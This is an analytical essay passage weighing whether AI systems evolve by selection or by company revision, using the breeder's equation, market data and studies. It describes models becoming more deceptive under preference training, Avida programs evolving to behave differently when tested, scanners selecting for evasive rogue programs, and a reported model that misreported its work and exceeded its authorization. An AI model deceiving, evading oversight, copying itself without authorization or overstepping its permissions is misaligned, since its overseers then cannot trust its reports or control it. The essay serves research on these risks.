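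Writers have drawn opposite forecasts from Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks infers that AI systems will become selfish. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that AI can meet the conditions but argues that companies, regulators and consumers push it toward obedience, helpfulness and even sycophancy. He adds that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. But retraining is transformational change, and it would reduce deception even if no model ever lost a user to another.

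Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) makes the still broader claim that AI systems "already meet these conditions" for evolution, and that evolution then happens whether or not anybody intends it. This may well be true on a minimal definition of evolution, but it would be equally true whether AI assistants grew blunter or more flattering every year.

### Settling the details in advance

To make a selection claim that could fail, its author has to settle four things before looking at the results:

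- **The trait**, and the test that measures it.
- **The unit**, such as a company, a product or a saved copy of a model.
- **The selector**, meaning whoever or whatever decides which units leave successors.
- **The time span.**

People most often leave out the selector. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warns that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. In a passage that Boudry quotes, it points out that selection acts on an AI system at several stages. A company may select for docility, a platform for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability. This is probably right, but with so many selectors, someone can nearly always find one that favored whichever trait spread.

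A claim that settles all four might read: "In the twelve months after January 1, users' choices among the ten companion apps with the most users on that date will raise average flattery by at least 0.03, on a test published beforehand." A rise of 0.01 or any fall would refute it.

### How much change should selection produce?

The figure of 0.03 should come from a calculation. Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the *breeder's equation*:

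*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the *selection differential*, the average value of a trait among the individuals that breed minus the average in the whole population. The *heritability*, *h*², is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit. *R* is the *response*, the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a field of maize averages 200 centimeters and the breeder sows seed only from plants that average 220, *S* is 20 centimeters. If *h*² is 0.5, *R* should be 10 centimeters, and the next crop should average 210.

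For AI assistants, *S* is the selection term of the Price equation. Suppose average flattery is 0.40, and users move toward the more flattering assistants until the average is 0.44, so *S* is 0.04. If the next generation of models retains half of that difference, average flattery rises by *R* = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. At that rate, it would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 in five generations.

The Price equation fits any history, but this forecast can fail, as long as researchers estimate *h*² and *S* beforehand. They can estimate *h*² from earlier generations, by checking how well each model's score predicts its successor's, and *S* from a randomized trial. If they instead calculate *h*² by dividing the observed change by *S*, the forecast will match whatever happened.

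The forecast also assumes that successors don't change for other reasons. If flattery rises by 0.10 in a generation when the equation predicts 0.02, selection explains at most a small part of the rise, and companies have probably been retraining their models to flatter.

A steady response requires fresh variation too. If successors keep half of every difference and nothing creates new ones, each generation halves the gaps between assistants and cuts the variance to a quarter of its previous value. *S* shrinks with the variance, from 0.04 to 0.01 and then 0.0025. The average then rises by 0.02, 0.005 and 0.00125, and the total rise never exceeds about 0.027.

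### Five predictions

Both accounts can explain why flattering assistants do well, but their predictions differ when products are alike, when the rules change, or when a trait benefits nobody.

| Selection account | Incentive account | Data needed | Result that would refute the selection account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flattery rises mainly through turnover, as users move to more flattering products | It rises mainly through revision, as companies change the products they have | Scores before and after every update, and counts of users who switch | Revision accounts for most of the rise |
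| 2. If every product is equally flattering, the rise stops | Companies go on raising flattery as long as it pays | Scores in a market where the products start out alike | Flattery rises as fast there as in a varied market |
| 3. After incentives change, flattery changes only as users or money move | Companies respond once they notice the change, or even before it takes effect | Monthly scores before and after a new law or a change in pricing | Most of the response comes before users or money have moved |
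| 4. A trait that harms both maker and user can spread if it helps the system leave copies | Companies remove such a trait once they notice it | Copying rates, and separate measures of the harm to each side | Harmful traits that aid copying spread no more than harmful traits that don't |
| 5. Systems become better at evading an imperfect control | Evasion increases only where somebody gains from it | Escape rates over many generations, with and without the control | Escape rates stay flat, or rise just as much without the control |

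The first prediction distinguishes turnover from revision, but users who switch to a flattering assistant are also choosing what they like. So turnover is consistent with an incentive account that covers users as well as companies. It is evidence only against the version in which companies notice what is profitable and change their products accordingly. Even then, a trial has to show that users switched because of the flattery.

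One way to test the second prediction is to remove the variation among products but keep the companies competing. Suppose five companies license the same model, so all their assistants start with a flattery score of 0.4, and each company can retrain its own. If all five reach 0.5 within two months, before many users have switched, selection among the products can't be the reason. A monopoly would be a worse test. It also leaves users nothing to choose between, but a monopolist has less reason to please its customers, so both accounts predict slower change.

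For the third, suppose a new law makes companies pay for the harm that flattery causes. Flattering assistants become more expensive and lose users, so *S* is −0.04 and average flattery falls by 0.02 a generation. With two generations a year, a fall of 0.10 would take two and a half years. A company that reads the law could retrain its assistant in weeks, perhaps before the law takes effect. Users can't respond to a price rise that hasn't happened, but investors can anticipate the law, so a study should track funding as well as users. Companies may also be slow to retrain, so a delay supports selection only if individual assistants kept their old scores while the average fell.

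The fourth prediction is the most distinctive, but flattery is a poor trait for testing it because companies gain from flattery that keeps users, so the incentive account also explains it. A better candidate would be a tendency to write long, repetitive answers, which waste users' time and use more of the company's computing power. These answers also put more of the assistant's text on the internet, where other companies collect training data, so later models may develop the same tendency. Researchers could compare its spread with that of an equally annoying fault that leaves no text behind, such as mishearing spoken questions.

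They would have to define harm to the maker as what it loses by keeping the trait if its rivals don't change. Otherwise carelessness in the race game would count as harmful to the maker, because it leaves every laboratory worse off even though each gains from its own carelessness.

### Do imperfect controls breed resistance?

The fifth prediction comes from biology. When penicillin became available in the mid-1940s, it easily cured most infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. But according to the US National Academies, antibiotics have since driven infectious bacteria to evolve strong defenses against all but the newest drugs. Müller and his coauthors expect something similar of AI. They warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like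 organisms may soon emerge*.

Suppose 1,000 rogue programs are running, and ten of them can hide from a scanner. Each sweep deletes 95% of the visible programs and 20% of the hidden ones.

| | Programs left | Share that can hide |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1% |
| After one sweep | 58 | 14% |
| After two | 9 | 72% |
| After three | 5 | 98% |

The imperfect scanner has raised the share of evasive programs from 1% to 98%, but it has also deleted all but five programs. If the survivors can copy themselves until there are 1,000 again, the next sweep will delete only about a fifth of them. If they can't, the scanner has nearly solved the problem. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the programs control their own copying.

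Resistance also requires a variant that can resist. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet no strain evolved to evade the vaccine and the disease disappeared, so imperfect control can succeed. But Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated, so AI developers shouldn't count on the same luck.

A fair test would start two identical populations of self-copying programs in a sealed environment and apply the scanner to only one. After twenty generations, the researchers would test both populations against that scanner and a second, unfamiliar one. If selection bred resistance, the exposed population should evade the first scanner better than the unexposed population does, and probably by a smaller margin for the second. The researchers would also have to avoid training the programs on the scanner's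 verdicts, because a single program with no rivals might learn to evade it that way.

Biologists also test numerical forecasts of antibiotic resistance. Lilja, Allen and Waclaw (2026), in *Simple birth-death-mutation models predict some—but not all—aspects of the experimental evolution*, grew bacteria in conditions that closely matched the assumptions of a widely used model. They compared its predictions with results such as how often resistance evolved and how long it took, and the model predicted some results but not others. Since the model partly failed even in conditions arranged to suit it, we can't use a comparison with bacteria to predict how fast evasion would spread among AI systems.

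### The 2026 exchange about evolvable AI

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller and his coauthors use *evolvable AI* to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their *breeder* scenarios, AI is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. In their *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. One example is Tierra, in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and cheats evolve in such systems although nobody selects for them.

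Müller and his coauthors doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. Selecting cattle for traits such as milk didn't make them harder to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence might. Where companies publish their models, copying is also easy, and many users, hobbyists and rivals do the selecting. Müller and his coauthors think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary that condenses his essay on the brooms. He argues that selection isn't blind just because many people do the selecting. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central program, but they were still breeders. Differences in what people select for may even make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeders have produced both terriers and poodles. Müller and his coauthors see the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a system of coding agents that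 rewrite themselves, as edging toward an ecosystem. Boudry gives the same answer here, since people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents leave offspring.

Boudry is right about this, but his evidence about intelligence is weaker. He observes that chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so we can learn little from it about agents that can write software and spend money.

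The most useful part of his reply judges deception by a standard like the working rule for flattery. Under this standard, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations because they are deceptive, and their successors would have to inherit that trait. Researchers could measure whether this happens.

Boudry goes further in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, and claims that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. This would be false wherever users stay with an assistant because it tells them pleasant falsehoods and the company bases its next model on the version that kept them. The trial of flattering and blunt assistants could help to show whether that happens.

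### Evidence and precaution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer partly by pointing to the limits of testing. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behavior, and behavior during tests may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be one in 1,000, because a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. At a million conversations a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

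Boudry accepts that such testing carries risks, but repeats his earlier point that breeders long managed without genetics. Unlike a faulty AI model, however, one badly bred dog can't harm a million households at once. Rare failures are hard to detect because doing so takes a large sample, and this would be equally true of a model that never had a rival or a successor. The difficulty is therefore a good reason for caution about AI, but it isn't evidence of selection.

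Müller and his coauthors also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, in some cases without authorization. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, and they say that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Researchers could test three claims in this exchange: that imperfect controls produce evasion, that selecting for intelligence makes systems harder to control, and that deceptive variants outcompete honest ones. To test the second, they could apply the same controls to successive generations of a model, each given the same amount of safety training.

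The argument for acting before those results arrive is precautionary. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, according to which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. The declaration refers to cost-effective measures, so applying it requires some weighing of costs, which the worst-case rule leaves out. They are also alarmed that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. That agreement is weak evidence, because both reason from the same evolutionary theory and Müller and colleagues cite his paper to support their own argument.

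Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. But he allows that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and his coauthors go much further and want centralized human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with letting companies publish their models' weights. Precaution could justify either policy, depending on the drawbacks, but it isn't evidence of whether selection is already happening.

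### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't enforce it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing an AI system, including the tools and software around the model, for five properties:

1. It can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
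2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in a heritable form.
3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its code, fine-tuning or merging models.
4. It faces selection pressure from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion.
5. It has access to an environment, for example through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's workflows.

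Nearly every commercial AI system has the fourth property, and any agent that can use a browser has the fifth, so the first three are more informative, especially autonomous replication. Rana and Singh illustrate the urgency of the matter with Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a long run. This example has only some of the properties, and it shows transformational change in one agent rather than selection.

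Rana and Singh also list conditions for release, including no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, variants that developers can revoke, and shutdown tests specified in advance. They give no numerical limits, although biologists have one for engineered organisms. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* reports an American guideline under which an escape rate below one in 100 million cells is acceptably safe, and warns that this may not be enough as people use such organisms on a larger scale. In a culture of a trillion cells, almost 10,000 could escape without exceeding that limit.

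A comparable figure for AI would be the average number of unauthorized copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If the average is 0.8, one escaped program leads to about five in total, including itself, before the line dies out. If it is 1.2, the twentieth generation will contain about 38 programs on average, and the number will keep growing. Regulators could set a limit well below 1 and require developers to test for it in sealed environments.

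Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. With those records and a score for each version, researchers could estimate how much of a trait passes from one version to the next, which is the *h*² in the breeder's equation.

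## Checking the predictions against the record of AI systems

The closest thing to a public lineage record for AI is on Hugging Face, a platform where companies and hobbyists publish models for others to download and adapt. People who upload a model can name the one they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. These data, like most data on AI systems, were not collected to compare selection with incentives, so we have to check whether each study shows *sorting* among systems that stay the same, *revision* of the systems themselves, or neither.

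### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analyzed 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One of their family trees starts with an IBM language model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had 18 children, but only two had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' *metadata*, tags such as license, languages and task. They looked at models that developers had made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. Relatives resembled each other much more than random pairs did, so for these traits, models on Hugging Face seem to meet the third part of the working rule, that successors resemble their parents more than they resemble the average.

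However, sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose a parent has 20 tags, and two of them change at random in each of its two children. Each child shares 18 tags with the parent, but the children share only about 16 with each other. If the same two tags change in the same way in both children, they share all 20 with each other and 18 with the parent. Developers who adapt the same model must often be making similar changes.

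Laufer and colleagues found several such directions:

- **License.** About 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licenses. The changes mostly went from restrictive licenses to permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.
- **Language.** Parents tended to list many languages and children only a few, usually including English.
- **Task.** The task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering, which ran roughly from basic text processing to generating and classifying content.
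- **Documentation.** A child's description was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models had descriptions with wording that software had inserted automatically.

They suggest that models are evolving in response to environmental pressures, such as the demand for English-language products. But each of these findings describes a difference between parent and child, so it is evidence of revision. Suppose 50 models have restrictive licenses and 50 have permissive ones, and each has one child. If ten children of the restrictive models switch to permissive licenses and none switch the other way, the permissive share rises from 50% to 60%, but the selection term is zero because both types left equally many offspring.

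To find sorting, someone would have to check whether permissive licenses cause models to have more children. A first attempt would be fairly easy because the dataset records licenses, downloads and family ties, but a famous company's model may attract more adaptations whatever its license.

The study also provides little evidence about flattery. A developer could make a model much more flattering without changing its tags, and siblings' tags may match partly because the same software filled them in. To estimate how well flattery passes from parent to child, researchers would have to download a sample of families and test how the models behave.

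### How users move between models

The best public data on how people choose among models come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It counts usage in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A developer who requests a particular version usually gets the same weights each time, so OpenRouter's users come closer than chatbot users to choosing among fixed systems.

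Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily usage of 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined how usage changed after three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but usage of the rival models he compared it with showed no obvious change. Two new Gemini models from Google also gained users quickly, and no competitor's usage obviously fell.

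The Claude release looks like sorting if we count versions, because users moved from one fixed model to another, but it looks like revision if we count companies, because Anthropic's customers stayed and got a different model. The Gemini releases could also count as sorting, since a model that brings in new users gains share even if its rivals lose no users.

Fradkin and three coauthors replaced this preliminary work with a larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). They found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most used models at the end of 2025 had accounted for 20% of usage four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year, so usage also shifted between companies, much faster than it usually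 does between manufacturers.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens and also found large shifts. Openly published Chinese models went from as little as 1.2% of weekly usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. If those models had differed from the rest by 0.2 in flattery, a shift of that size would have moved average flattery by almost 0.06. But nobody measured their flattery, so we don't know whether the shift moved the average up, down or not at all.

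These studies therefore show sorting, but not sorting by flattery or deception. The two teams also disagree somewhat about how much sorting there was. Aubakirova and colleagues say open models reached about a third of usage by late 2025 and kept their gains, while Demirer and colleagues say the models' share stayed below 30% and had fallen since August. Differences in how the teams treated free requests might explain some of the disagreement.

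It is also unclear how often customers compare models. Demirer and colleagues had records of individual firms from Microsoft's Azure service, which offers fewer models. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in April 2026. Trying a second model seems common, but using several regularly is less so.

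OpenRouter's data are a poor test of the claim about flattery. They exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and programming accounts for about half of recent usage. A programmer has good reason to drop an assistant that praises broken code. Role-play, one of the next largest uses at roughly 15%, would be a better place to look for selection in favor of flattery.

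Using existing models and usage data, researchers could run one flattery test on every model that OpenRouter still offers, weight each score by the model's share of tokens each month, and calculate how much shifts in usage between models changed the average score. For openly published models, they could also test versions that companies no longer offer. The result would show whether users moved toward more or less flattering models, but not whether flattery was the reason.

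### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied deception more directly. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. The audience consisted of 20 characters played by another AI model, GPT-4o mini. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
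2. Each character commented on both messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the one the majority preferred. In a second version, called *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.
4. They tested the trained model against the original on 1,024 products, candidates or stories that it hadn't seen in training.

They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems such as false claims about a product, and had people check GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows the results for text feedback. "Deceptive messages" means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

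| Task and model | Win rate of trained model against original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

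Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, was from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

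The results are weaker evidence that deception helps a model win. After training, Llama's social media posts were less deceptive but still beat the original model's. When El and Zou trained Qwen to write sales pitches without giving it the characters' comments in training, misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but Qwen won only 50.1% of the time. In a test with real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original's 56% of the time. That suggests the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but El and Zou didn't test whether the false claims were the reason.

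This is revision, even though it is described as competition. Both competing messages came from the same model, so no rival model was displaced when one message won. El and Zou did select among messages by discarding the losing ones, but they used the winning ones to change the model itself. The trained model competed against the original only afterward, and the result didn't determine which of them had successors. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o using feedback from its own users.

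Sorting between the same two models would have had a smaller effect. If the original and trained versions of Llama each started with half of all customers for sales pitches, an average of 2.44% of pitches would be deceptive. If every customer then switched to the trained version, the figure would rise only to 2.60%, and it would stay there until someone introduced a more deceptive model.

An experiment on selection would need a population of models:

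1. Collect 20 models that differ in how often they deceive, and measure this before they compete.
2. Let them compete for customers without training any of them on the results.
3. After each round, replace the population with copies of the models, in proportion to how many customers each won. Make small random changes to the copies.
4. Run a second population in which chance decides how many copies each model gets.
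5. Run a third in which every model gets one successor, retrained on customers' choices.

If, across several repetitions, deception rises in the first population but not in the second, selection is responsible. Comparing the first with the third would show whether selection or retraining has the larger effect on deception. The researchers should also include pairs of models that differ only in deceptiveness.

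### Digital organisms and bred agents

Biologists and computer scientists have run populations of programs that reproduce. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray started one such system, Tierra, with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Copying errors produced variants, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which lacked the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. They spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Boudry adds that parasites of these parasites evolved.

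Tierra is a clear case of selection producing a trait, parasitism, that nobody asked for. The incentive account explains little about this case, because nothing in Tierra corresponds to a company that could notice the parasites and remove them.

Avida, a later system, protects each program's memory from the others, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise unless researchers deliberately allow them. But a surprising result in Avida bears more directly on deception. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, he tested it in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Copying rates leveled off for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the programs had evolved to detect the inputs he used in the test and to stop copying themselves when they received them.

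He then changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs then only sometimes did the things that sped up their copying, so a fraction of them passed the test. This closely resembles Hendrycks's worry about systems that behave well only when tested, and it is the best evidence here that selection can produce programs that evade an imperfect control. None of the programs had goals or understood that they were being tested. However, they copied themselves over very many generations, with random mutations and a fixed test, while AI companies release a few versions a year and can change their tests between releases.

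*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks some as parents. Each parent rewrites its own code to produce a new agent, and the system discards offspring that don't qualify for the archive. This is successor selection, because the agents differ, better ones tend to leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit their parent's code.

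In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the programming tests and set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents can't change those rules. So the system is evidence that developers can breed AI agents, but not that breeding makes agents selfish. We would learn more about selection for deception if someone scored each agent in the archive for honesty and checked whether less honest agents had more offspring.

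Later systems have changed what gets selected. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. For example, one agent might solve 50% of its test problems but have descendants that average 40%, while another solves 45% and has descendants that average 55%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would favor the first, while one based on their descendants' scores would favor the second. This resembles biological fitness, although it measures success at programming rather than number of offspring.

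*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in other recent systems, agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. That gives people less control over where new variants come from. But as long as people set the test for success, they still choose what to breed for, even if the agents find unexpected ways to pass it. An agent that could change the test, or copy itself without passing it, would be closer to Tierra.

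### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to users.

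This was selection inside OpenAI, not by the market, because the company kept an old version and rejected a new one before customers could choose it. The extra deceptiveness appeared while OpenAI was developing the new model, not through market competition between the two versions, and OpenAI's own tests then stopped it from spreading.

The decision is also some evidence of how OpenAI's actual routine compares with its written one. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to block launches over behavior problems, and here it did. But Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It also came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, so the company may have been unusually cautious that month. A harder test of the routine would be a model that failed the same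 evaluations in a year without such incidents, while a rival was about to release something better.

An incentive account can easily explain the decision, because a deceptive agent could have driven away OpenAI's customers and brought in regulators. Hendrycks could reply that a model that hid its deception better might have passed, just as some of Ofria's programs did. No such model appears in the reports, and one would be hard to find. OpenAI could look for one by giving its released models tests that its developers had never used to train or choose them, and checking whether deception was more common than in the original tests.

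### Results for the five predictions

The table lists a verdict on each prediction of the selection account. "Untested" means that none of these studies collected the necessary data, though others may have.

| Prediction of the selection account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flattery rises mainly through turnover | Untested | OpenRouter's users move between models quickly, but nobody combined their choices with flattery scores. The GPT-4o update was a revision |
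| 2. If every product is equally flattering, the rise stops | Contradicted in a simulation, for deception; untested in a market | El and Zou's models usually became more deceptive through training, without any variation between rival models |
| 3. After incentives change, flattery changes only as users or money move | Untested | OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before users could respond to it, but no study followed flattery before and after a change in incentives |
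| 4. A trait that harms both maker and user can spread if it helps the system leave copies | Untested for commercial AI | Tierra's parasites spread without anyone wanting them, but Tierra has no makers or users of the relevant kind |
| 5. Systems become better at evading an imperfect control | Supported for digital organisms; untested for commercial AI | Programs in Avida evolved to stop copying themselves during Ofria's test, though he had no matching population without the test |
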